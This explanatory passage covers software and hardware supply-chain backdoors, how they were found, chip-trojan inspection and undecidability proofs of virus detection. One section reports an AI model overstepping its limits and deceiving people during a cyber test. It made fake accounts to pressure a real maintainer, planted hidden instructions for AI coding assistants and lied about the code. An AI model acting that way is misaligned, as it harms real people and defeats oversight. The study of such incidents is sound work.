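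Some of Jia Tan's behavior looks odd in hindsight. Their expertise seemed to grow very quickly, and they gave the project an extraordinary amount of time. But Przymus and Durieux conclude that such signs often can't distinguish an attacker from a skilled and enthusiastic volunteer. A maintainer who suspects every helpful newcomer will also drive away people the project needs.

Their study has one attacker and no comparison group, so it can't show how many honest contributors a given warning sign would flag. A rule against GitHub accounts created in 2021 or later, for example, would have flagged five of the 24 developers who took part in the project in the months after Jansen's change, and at least some of those five were probably ordinary newcomers.

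Requiring a second person to approve new binary files and releases may be more practical, because the rule applies to everyone and nobody has to judge a colleague's character. Jia Tan added the test files to the repository without a pull request. But a second person is hard to find. xz had one exhausted volunteer until Jia Tan arrived, and it gained another long-term maintainer only after the attack made it famous.

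Jia Tan's translations covered so many languages that Przymus and Durieux suspect they were automatic. They warn that language models could make a convincing record of contributions much easier to produce, and suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person who ran it.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real maintainer

In July 2026 an AI model attacked a real open-source project without anyone asking it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well seven models could break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In ten of the 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of those ten, out of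 its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake accounts, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. It also hid instructions on the page for any AI coding assistants that might read it. The Record reported that when a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, Mythos 5 rewrote the history of its changes, claimed it had included the code by accident, and timed new endorsements from its fake accounts to look independent. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

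Mythos 5 also used false supporters and a ready excuse, as in the xz attack, but it moved much faster. Jia Tan waited nearly 28 months between the first patch and the backdoored release. Mythos 5's whole attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), and it did not earn anyone's trust first. Its purpose was also narrower, because it was still trying to solve its assigned task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI doesn't accept this as a full explanation, because models also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

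Another possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was fictional. It had referred to the people it was deceiving as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by returning the model to the moment before it submitted the code, this time in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted into this summary as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

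With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When the researchers let it keep working instead of asking, it attacked every time, even with all 16 additions. A further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 trials. The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files.

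This is good evidence that a mistaken belief does not explain the attack, since the model went ahead even when it could give the right answer. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in five other models. But the trials replayed one incident in an artificial setting, so the rates may not hold for other tasks.

Models may already be able to imitate Jia Tan's patience, though none of this shows that they can match Jia Tan's skill, since a human maintainer saw through the attempt. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, ran a similar simulated test on a newer OpenAI model and found that it sometimes submitted harmless contributions before malicious ones. They think the model's awareness of being in a simulation may partly explain this behaviour. An agent that did the same on the real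 internet could build a good reputation in many projects at once, with far less effort than the years of work Jia Tan put into one.

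## Finding hidden code by the odd behaviour of running programs

Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, found the xz backdoor on 28 March 2024, 33 days after its release, because a program on his computer was using too much processor time. Nobody had found it by reading xz's source code or rebuilding the package. Similar side effects exposed several other well-known implants (malicious code planted in someone else's software).

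### Half a second at login

Freund was measuring how small changes affected PostgreSQL's speed and wanted the machine to be otherwise idle. In *A backdoor in xz* (2024), a discussion on LWN, he recalled noticing that sshd, the remote login server, was surprisingly busy, even though the login attempts were failing immediately because of wrong user names. The attempts probably came from strangers. *The XZ Backdoor* (2024), on bentsukun.ch, notes that any computer exposed to the internet regularly gets failed logins from attackers and security scanners.

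Freund ran a profiler, which records where a program spends its time. Much of the time went to code in liblzma, xz's compression library, that the profiler couldn't match to any named function. He then remembered that a few weeks earlier, after some package updates, the memory checker valgrind had reported an odd error during his automated PostgreSQL tests. When he timed a failed login, it took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it.

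The extra half second came from the backdoor's search for the memory addresses of certain functions, which it needed to take over sshd's check of users' keys. A library normally gets such addresses by declaring which functions it needs, but a compression library that declared login functions would have looked strange. The backdoor instead read through the symbol tables, which match function names to addresses, and Freund identified this as the slow step. The search ran while sshd was starting, and sshd starts a fresh copy of itself for each connection, so every failed login repeated it. The memory errors occurred because the backdoor relied on a particular layout of the program's working memory, which some configurations didn't have.

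When Freund first started sshd by hand to investigate, the delay disappeared. The backdoor ran only if sshd appeared to have started as it normally does on a server. It stayed inactive if it detected a terminal session, environment settings that programmers use to trace how libraries load, or certain debuggers. Freund reproduced the delay by starting sshd with almost all of its usual environment settings removed.

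These precautions helped Freund, because he could switch the backdoor on and off by changing one harmless setting and so didn't need a separate clean copy of sshd for comparison. Even asking sshd to print its help text took about 0.5 seconds with the backdoor active and 0.01 seconds without it. Freund recorded the path the processor took through the program in each condition, looked for the point where the two paths diverged, and used a debugger to stop the program just before it. He was not a security researcher, as he told readers of his report, and he left parts of the code unexplained.

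Andres Freund at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of the xz package. He found the altered script in the release archive only after tracing the odd behaviour to liblzma. Once he knew that the package contained something malicious, the script was easier to recognise.

### Phone calls, wallets and a second phone

In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders put software on Vodafone Greece's telephone switches that copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, to phones the intruders controlled. Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007) report in *The Athens Affair* that the software altered the command that lists the programs running on a switch, so that it left out the software's own programs. Typing six spaces after an ordinary command turned off the record of what an operator did next. They suspect that the software also falsified the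 checksums, short codes that technicians use to check that a program hasn't changed.

On 24 January 2005 the intruders installed an update that stopped some text messages from getting through. The switch automatically reported the failures, and Vodafone asked the manufacturer, Ericsson, to diagnose them. The switch saved copies of its whole memory at regular intervals, and Ericsson's investigators examined these. They found two areas containing the tapped phone numbers, and then the program itself, which was equivalent to about 6,500 lines of source code. The intruders had falsified what operators saw on their screens but not the saved copies.

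A much smaller mistake exposed the attack on event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, in 2018. A new maintainer had made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream, and a malicious version of that package appeared on 5 October. It was meant to steal from users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the payload was encrypted in a file disguised as test data, and the key was the description of the program being built, so the payload could be decrypted only in Copay's build. But the code attempted the decryption wherever it ran, using a function that the makers of Node.js, the system that runs such programs, had marked as outdated.

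On 29 October a programmer complained that nodemon, a development tool that used event-stream, was printing a warning about this function. *Deprecation warning at start*, the nodemon discussion, includes the warning's trace, which listed the exact file and position of the call. About three weeks after the complaint, another programmer followed the trace and found what looked like a disguised payload. A later commenter remarked that the recommended function, which has the same name with "iv" added to the end, would have produced no warning. By then, Copay had already released several versions containing the malicious code.

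The attackers who compromised the network management company SolarWinds altered its build process, so nobody could have found their code by reviewing SolarWinds' source. They tested this method with harmless code in October 2019. Kevin Mandia, who ran the security company FireEye, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that from March 2020 they used it to send a backdoor to more than 17,000 organisations.

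In late November, FireEye, one of the victims, received an alert that someone had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) describes such alerts as common when popular new phones come out. FireEye checked anyway and learned that the employee had not registered the phone. About 100 investigators then followed every lead they could find until the only thing left was a SolarWinds server, which held the earliest evidence of the intrusion. There, in what Mandia told senators was "the last place you'd look", they found the implant after translating the server's software back into more than a million lines of low-level instructions.

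Others had seen signs of the compromise months earlier. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* quotes a WIRED report that the US Justice Department noticed in late May 2020 that one of its SolarWinds servers was communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department brought in Microsoft and Mandiant, which FireEye owned, but nobody understood what the traffic meant. SolarWinds' engineers looked for a flaw and found none, and another security firm, Palo Alto Networks, saw odd activity on its server in September, according to the same reporting quoted by ReversingLabs.

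### Discoveries within hours

Two more recent attacks failed faster. On 8 September 2025, attackers who had tricked a developer into giving up an account added code to at least 18 widely used JavaScript packages to redirect cryptocurrency payments. Harel's *npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports that the first malicious versions appeared at 13:16 UTC and that people had identified the problem by about 15:20. Jscrambler's *The npm chalk and debug attack proves again* describes failed builds as one of the first public signs. The attackers had used a function that older versions of Node.js lack, so builds on those versions stopped with an error. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Aikido, a Belgian company that automatically scans package updates, also detected the code.

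On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public collection of packages for the Python language. Programmers use LiteLLM to connect their software to AI models from different companies, and download it about 3 million times a day. PyPI's incident report traces the attack to a publishing credential exposed through Trivy, a tool the project relied on. The new version stole passwords and keys. Its code ran whenever Python started, and one of the first things it did was start Python again, which ran the code again, and so on.

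Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, restarted his laptop after it froze with 11,000 processes running, then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to investigate. According to the transcript in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), Claude first told him that the suspicious commands were "not malware", because programming tools, including Claude Code itself, often encode commands in the same way. McMahon didn't believe it and kept asking. Claude found the malicious file 27 minutes after the investigation began. It also noticed that LiteLLM's public repository had no matching release, which someone could have spotted without a crash.

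| Implant | What people noticed | Time to first known sign | Time to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece | Undelivered text messages | 5½ months | 7 months |
| event-stream | A warning about an outdated function | 24 days | About 6½ weeks |
| SolarWinds | Unfamiliar traffic, then an unexpected second phone | About 2 months | About 9 months |
| xz Utils | Memory errors, then slow logins | 9 days | 33 days |
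| JavaScript packages, 2025 | Failed builds | Within about 2 hours | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM | A frozen laptop | 17 minutes | 48 minutes |

The times are measured from when the malicious code was installed or released. For xz and SolarWinds, people took longer to understand the first sign than it took to appear.

### Why hidden code shows when it runs

Malicious code makes a program do extra work, which can slow it down, use more memory, add network traffic, or make it fail on systems that the code's author didn't test. Much of the extra work in these cases came from hiding the code. The xz backdoor searched the symbol tables because it had to find the functions it needed without requesting them openly. The event-stream attackers had encrypted their payload, so they needed a function to decrypt it.

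The secret string in the login program's password check is plain to any reader, but it adds only one comparison to each login, which is too little to measure. Hiding malicious code from readers often takes extra code that changes how the program behaves. A flaw disguised as a mistake avoids this trade-off. Åkesson's warhead program needs no decryption, search or network connection, and its running time would look normal. Watching programs run is therefore much better at catching elaborate implants than simple, deniable ones.

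An observer also needs something to compare a side effect with. Most people would see nothing odd in a login that takes 0.8 seconds, but Freund knew that a login with an invalid user name should need hardly any work. The programmers at Bell Labs knew that a compiler should not keep growing. FireEye could ask its employee about the phone. The Justice Department knew the traffic was unusual, but apparently had no way of telling what SolarWinds' software should have been sending.

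The observer then needs a reason to keep investigating, because most odd behaviour has an ordinary cause. Some users of Gentoo, another version of Linux, saw crashes on the day of the malicious xz release. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, these seem to have come from an ordinary bug in the new way of choosing a checksum routine, since Gentoo's sshd did not load liblzma. The backdoor did cause the memory errors on Red Hat's systems nine days later, but both problems looked like the usual bugs in a new version. Freund kept investigating because he needed a machine with little background activity for his measurements.

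AI assistants make it easier to investigate odd behaviour. McMahon wrote that he would never have found the malicious file on his own. But an assistant trained on thousands of harmless explanations will tend to offer one, which is usually right. Claude's first explanation was reasonable but wrong, and a less stubborn user might have accepted it.

### Implants that nobody notices

The table includes only cases that somebody found, so it can't show how often watching running programs works. Suppose attackers plant 100 implants, of which 20 are clumsy and 80 are careful. If investigators find all the clumsy ones and five of the careful ones, the public record will contain 25 implants, 80% of them clumsy. Anyone who studied that record would conclude that attackers usually make mistakes, although 75 careful implants would still be in place.

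The implant in the Greek case could easily have gone undiscovered. It ran for more than five months without anyone acting on a sign of it, and its discovery resulted from an update the intruders chose to install. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that Vodafone already had enough data to find the taps much sooner. Nobody had a reason to compare its call records statistically, but doing so might have revealed that calls to the intruders' phones coincided with calls by the people they were tapping.

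SolarWinds' customers had even less to notice. The attackers later broke into only about 100 of the organisations that received the backdoor, and the alert at FireEye came from one of those break-ins. At most of the others, nobody used the backdoor. Before senators asked how to prevent a repetition, Mandia had warned them that there was "no magic wand" for finding the next implant.

A completely dormant implant may leave nothing to observe. The xz backdoor was only partly dormant, because it waited for the attacker's certificate but ran a slow preparation at every start. Delaying its search until the certificate arrived would have been hard, because Linux would by then have locked the table the backdoor needed to change. Other attackers don't face that constraint. OSV's *MAL-2026-11203* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a JavaScript package that downloaded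 and ran a hidden program only during a real installation. Someone who only loaded the package would have seen nothing unusual. The entry credits Amazon Inspector, an automatic scanner, with the report.

These cases don't establish an average lifetime for malicious packages, and they vary widely. The LiteLLM attack was discovered in under an hour, while OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks such attacks, describes a five-month case involving a single developer's packages. It argues that npm's usual response, removing one bad version of one package, fails when an attacker controls the developer's computer and can infect every new release. Even for LiteLLM, the length of exposure is uncertain. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads of the malicious version. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned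 litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* reports 47,000 in 46 minutes, but in McMahon's transcript the package is still available 66 minutes after its upload.

### Was the xz discovery luck?

Freund's first public post about the backdoor began "I accidentally found a security issue", and he told LWN's readers that the discovery had "required a lot of coincidences". One reader thought everyone had been "very, very lucky" and asked whether they would be as lucky next time. The hosts of the podcast Oxide and Friends disagreed with the emphasis on luck and credited Freund's habit of digging into details.

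A broader version of their argument is that when thousands of people run the same software, one of them is likely to have the right habit and the right reason to look. Suppose each user has one chance in 10,000 of noticing a side effect and tracing it to its cause. With 10,000 independent users, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and with 50,000 it is over 99%. Someone is then very likely to find the implant, though luck determines who. In the LiteLLM attack, for example, the discussion in *Tell HN* shows that another user, investigating separately, found malicious code in the package on the same day as McMahon.

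The calculation depends on two conditions that attackers can change. The first is how many people could notice the side effect. If only 100 users ever experience it, the chance of discovery falls to 1%, so attackers benefit from targeting a single company or switching the payload off on most computers. The event-stream attackers tried to do this and failed only because their decryption code ran everywhere. The second condition is that each user's chance of finding the code is independent of the others'. Jia Tan's false fix gave everyone who saw the memory errors the same reason to stop looking. In the LiteLLM case, hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public discussion of the problem, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), which made it harder for users to share what they had found.

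For xz, both views are partly right. Someone was quite likely to discover the backdoor eventually, because it had been running for weeks on test versions of Linux, whose users include many developers who measure and debug software for a living. It was much less certain that anyone would find it before it reached ordinary servers, since Jia Tan had already corrected the memory errors in version 5.6.1 and might have removed the delay in the next version.

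Users can find an implant only after it has reached some of them, so this defence works best when new software spreads slowly. A company that waited a day before installing any new package would have avoided both the LiteLLM attack and the JavaScript attack of 2025. It would still have installed the SolarWinds backdoor, which nobody recognised for about nine months. Waiting also protects a company only if others install the package sooner. McMahon's laptop downloaded the malicious version of LiteLLM six minutes after its release. If every user had waited a day, the laptop would not have crashed until the following morning.

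## Malicious changes to chips and the limits of physical inspection

Even a program built from a tiny seed and checked with independent compilers runs on a processor that other people designed and made. Thompson expected backdoors to be harder to detect at lower levels of the machine, and the chip is the lowest level. Engineers call a malicious change to a chip a hardware trojan. Researchers have built several and measured how well inspectors can find such changes by stripping a chip down and photographing its circuits.

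### From design files to silicon

A processor begins as source code. Engineers describe its behaviour in a specialised language such as VHDL, often adding ready-made blocks from other companies. Software translates the description into a list of gates (small circuits that each perform a logical operation) and the connections between them. Other software then arranges the gates and wires on the chip and produces a layout file, which gives the exact shapes in every layer. Most design companies send this file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others. The foundry produces masks, which are stencils for printing each layer onto silicon, and uses them to make the chips. The chips are then tested and packaged.

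A dishonest engineer, a supplier of ready-made blocks or a tampered design tool can introduce a trojan before the layout is finished. After that, someone can still alter the layout file or the masks. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one employee with access to the files, or an outsider who intercepted them, could do this without the whole foundry's cooperation. Attackers can also swap finished chips for altered ones on the way to the customer.

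Reviewers can, at least in principle, read a trojan in the original design description, but one added at the foundry isn't in any of the design company's files. The company can find it only by examining the chips.

### Extra gates that help an attacker's software

King, Tucek and colleagues (2008), in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, altered the description of Leon3, an open-source processor with about 1.8 million gates. One of their changes took 68 lines and added 959 gates. The processor stopped keeping ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory when a chosen sequence of bytes passed through it. A program with no special rights could then gain administrator rights.

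Their other change took 117 lines and 1,341 gates, and gave the processor a hidden mode of operation. The attacker sends the computer an unexpected network packet, which the operating system has to read before it can discard it. During that read, the processor recognises a trigger and copies instructions from the packet into a reserved part of its own fast memory. When someone later logs in with the password "letmein", these instructions make the password check succeed. The result is much like Thompson's backdoor, but the login program and the compiler are both clean, in source and in binary.

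Software checks cannot be relied on to find this attack, because the processor controls what all software can read. The attack also had little effect on speed if the attacker logged in quickly and the hidden mode then switched itself off. Leaving the mode on slowed test programs by an average of 13%, which an observant user might notice. King and colleagues ran their processor on a reconfigurable test chip and did not have it manufactured. Anyone who carefully read the 117 extra lines would also discover the changes.

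### Altered doping

*Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack, first presented in 2013, that adds no gates or wires. Chipmakers "dope" silicon with traces of other elements, making each region p-type or n-type. The pattern of these regions determines how the transistors work. In an inverter, the simplest gate, one transistor connects the output to the power supply when the input is 0, and another connects it to ground when the input is 1. Becker and colleagues swapped the type of doping in parts of both transistors. This permanently connected the output to the power supply and cut it off from ground, so the gate always output 1.

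"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" describes a malicious change to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator, which computers use to create secret keys, calculates 128-bit numbers from a 256-bit internal state. An attacker can fix part of that state to reduce the strength of the numbers from 128 bits to any smaller figure. At 32 bits, someone who knew the fixed values would have only about 4.3 billion possibilities to try. The numbers would still look random to everyone else, because the generator scrambles its state with a strong cipher. The altered design passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of randomness tests.

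An inspector who compares a chip's visible wiring with the layout won't detect altered doping, because the two still match. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) explain in *A2* that this method also has a drawback for the attacker. Doping can only modify existing circuits, so it is hard to create an elaborate trigger, and a gate that is always wrong is more likely to fail an ordinary test. A random number generator is an unusually good target because testers can't know what its next output should be.

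### A circuit that charges up

Yang and colleagues wanted a trojan with a good trigger that was still very small. A digital trigger that counts rare events needs many gates. They replaced the counter with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, and connected it to a wire that normal programs seldom switch on and off. Each time the wire switches, a small capacitor tops up the main one and raises its voltage V:

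```
rise = small × (supply − V) ÷ (small + main)
```

Here "small" and "main" are the capacities of the two capacitors. If the main one is nine times as large, each switch closes a tenth of the gap between V and the supply voltage. With a 1-volt supply and no leakage, V would be 0.10 after one switch and 0.19 after two, and would pass 0.5 on the seventh. In practice, charge leaks away between switches, so an occasional switch has no lasting effect, but an attacker's program can switch the wire fast enough to fill the main capacitor. The circuit then changes the bit that records whether a program has full control of the processor.

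The team built the attack into an open-source processor that can run Linux and had the chip manufactured. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary test programs triggered it. It needed as little as one added gate, compared with 91 for the team's digital version. The gate fitted into empty space on the finished layout, so a foundry employee could add it without moving anything else. Reviewing the design files would not reveal it, and functional testing would be very unlikely to trigger it.

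### Testing a chip without opening it

Electrical tests feed inputs to a chip and check its outputs. They work well for finding manufacturing defects because testers know which gates should be there and can choose inputs that exercise each one. Testers can't do this for gates they don't know about, and a chip has too many possible internal states to test them all. King and colleagues calculated that even a modest processor has at least 2^655,872.

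Testers can also measure side channels (physical effects such as power use, heat and small delays) and compare them with those of a "golden chip" known to be clean. According to Becker and colleagues, these methods typically miss trojans smaller than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. King's hidden mode, at about one gate in 1,300, is near that limit, and A2 is well below it. The team estimated that A2's trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the whole processor used about 20 milliwatts, or 40,000 times as much. Many earlier detection methods had also assumed that a trojan would consist of digital logic. In response, Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, proposed a detector built into the chip, though a dishonest foundry could try to alter the detector too.

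### Four chips compared with their design files

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well imaging works on complete modern chips. They used four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, where smaller numbers mean newer processes and finer circuits. Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, altered the design files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023). The chips then appeared to have been changed when compared with their files.

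Moos made ten changes per chip at random positions. The changes involved standard cells, the ready-made gates from which designers assemble a chip. The chip seemed to have a working cell in four places where the file showed only filler, and the wrong cell in six others. The rest of the team didn't know where the changes were. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope, joined them and lined them up with the file. Software then compared the cells one by one.

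| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

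The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. About one alarm in 15 was real, and a person could check them all in a reasonable time. Some false alarms came from dust, which can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. The team found every added cell, which suggests that imaging would also find A2's extra gate, despite its small size.

The three misses were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Puschner and colleagues hoped that better microscopes and software would solve the problem. Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same pictures and found this was only partly true. They identified each type of cell by the positions of its vias, tiny metal connections that appear as bright dots. Their method caught all 24 replaced cells, including the three misses, but it raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip.

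But Moos had placed his changes at random, and an informed attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells on the 28-nanometre chip that do different jobs but have identical patterns of vias. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the closest pair on the 65-nanometre chip was a 97% match. Most of the lookalikes were logical opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. In a 28-nanometre design for another open-source processor, swapping two inverters for buffers gave every program full privileges. The researchers did not manufacture this design. It had no trigger, so a tester who tried a forbidden operation would have noticed that it succeeded.

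As a remedy, designers can avoid the nine types of cell that make up the five pairs. Doing so increased the area of the 28-nanometre design by only 0.013%. An attacker could still insert one of these cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

### Making altered doping visible

Becker and colleagues had assumed that inspecting the doping across a large chip was impractical. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, showed that an electron microscope can reveal it. The microscope's beam leaves the surface positively charged, and electrons flow in from the surrounding silicon to replace those lost. The doping determines how easily they flow, so contacts with a good supply of electrons look brighter than those with a poor supply.

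Sugawara and colleagues tested this on a chip that used altered doping to protect its design from copying, which relies on the same principle as the trojan. They could tell all four combinations of doping apart, although these looked almost the same under an optical microscope. The chip's circuits were large by modern standards, at 180 nanometres. Telling all four apart also required up to 16 times as many images as photographing a layer of wiring. They estimated that a small encryption circuit would need 77 images at the lower magnification used for wiring, so a full check of its doping could take more than 1,200. Inspectors can therefore find altered doping, but they need a reason to spend the extra time.

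### What a clean sample reveals about the other chips

Stripping a chip to its lowest layer destroys it, so an inspected chip can never go into a product. One good inspection could still find a flaw that an attacker added by altering the masks, because every chip made from them has it, but inspectors could miss the attack if only some of the finished chips were swapped.

Suppose 1% of a large shipment is altered and an inspector examines 100 chips chosen at random. Each has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that the sample contains no altered chip is

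0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If an attacker altered one chip in 100 and an inspector examined a random sample of 100, the inspector would miss the attack more than a third of the time, even if the inspection recognised every altered chip in the sample. If it recognised only half of them, the chance of missing the attack would be about 61%. Reducing that chance to 5% with perfect inspection would require a sample of 299 chips. Imaging took an average of 36.5 hours per chip in Puschner and colleagues' experiment, so one microscope would need about 15 months of continuous work to image that many. If the attacker altered only one chip in 10,000, perhaps those going to a particular customer, a random sample of 100 would include no altered chips about 99% of the time.

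Imaging also needs something trustworthy to compare the pictures with. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original design was clean. If someone had added King's 117 lines before the company produced the layout, the extra gates would be in both the layout file and the chip, so the two would match. A golden chip has a similar weakness. The surest way to show that a chip is clean is to take it apart, but then nobody can measure its power use, so testers have to assume that another chip from the same batch is just as clean.

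Imaging the inside of chips without damaging them would remove the need for sampling. X-rays can do this, and give the sharpest results at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that few chip companies can use routinely. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), which describes a faster laboratory instrument, notes that the industry has no great option for rapid, non-destructive in-house imaging at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres. A 500-nanometre resolution is far too coarse to distinguish the cells on a 28-nanometre chip. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) instead considers screening large numbers of parts with power measurements, because most organisations now rely on quick functional checks.

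### AI searches of design files

Trojans inserted before manufacturing leave traces in the design files, which software can search without destroying a chip. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) addresses how to find them in the design's list of connected gates without a golden chip, one known to be free of Trojans. Other researchers use language models to read the original design description, which includes names and comments that are lost when software converts it to that list.

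Attackers can also use AI to hide trojans. The survey *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes TrojanGYM, a system in which AI agents repeatedly rearrange a trojan until a detector misses it. The resulting trojans evaded neural-network detectors 83% of the time.

### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

Researchers created all the trojans described so far. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice. There were, however, confirmed cases of related crimes. Soviet agents modified typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow to copy what people typed. In 2010, US authorities charged a chip broker, VisionTech, with selling counterfeit parts, many of them destined for military and safety equipment. These cases show that bad hardware can get through a supply chain, but neither involved a hidden circuit inside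 a genuine chip.

The best-known allegation is still in dispute. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It cited 17 unnamed sources from government and the companies. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested.

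Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. By then nobody had publicly produced an altered board for independent experts to examine. The attack was technically plausible, and a clean sample could not rule it out, for the same reason that 100 clean chips could not, but the public record does not confirm that it happened. The report described an extra chip on a circuit board, which is much easier to find than two swapped cells among 1.5 million.

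## Why no program can detect all malicious programs

Source review, rebuilding, profiling and imaging each catch some malicious changes and miss others. Most of this effort would be unnecessary for software if a single program could always decide correctly whether any other program was malicious. Fred Cohen, whose work in the 1980s began the formal study of computer viruses, proved that no such program can exist.

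### Cohen's contradictory virus

A virus, in Cohen's definition, is a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, asks the reader to suppose that a procedure D can examine any program and always return the right answer, "true" for a virus and "false" for anything else. Someone could then write this program:

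```
program cv:
    if D(cv) is true:   stop
    otherwise:          infect another program
```

The program runs D on its own code, which it can obtain with the self-printing trick that Thompson used. There are two cases:

- If D returns "true", cv stops without infecting anything. It is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
- If D returns "false", cv infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.

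D has to return one answer or the other, so no such procedure can exist. The argument applies whether D checks a list of known viruses or uses an AI model, because cv could contain either program. In practice, though, an attacker would need a copy of D to write cv.

Attackers face similar limits. Cohen used the same kind of contradiction to show that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a program are equivalent. Thompson's altered compiler had to recognise the login program before adding the backdoor. Cohen suggested rewriting the login program and the compiler so thoroughly that the malicious code could not recognise them in the time available.

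### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and undecidable if no procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "password", which anyone can check with a search.

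The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer it in every case. His argument resembles Cohen's. It uses a program that runs forever if the procedure predicts it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts it will run forever.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for programs that send the user's password to a stranger. To find out whether some program P stops on input i, they could write:

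```
program t:
    run P on input i, blocking anything it tries to send
    send the password to a stranger
```

Program t leaks the password on its last line, which it reaches exactly when P stops. The checker's verdict on t would therefore show whether P stops, without anyone running t. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker can't exist. Blocking P's messages is necessary because P could otherwise leak the password itself and then run forever. Evans's proof about viruses in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* handles the same problem by redirecting P's file changes to temporary copies.

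The proof works for other properties if the last line of t runs a program that has the property. This assumes that a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property. If such a program has the property, the last line should instead run a program that lacks it, and the checker's answer has to be reversed.

### One virus that no detector gets right

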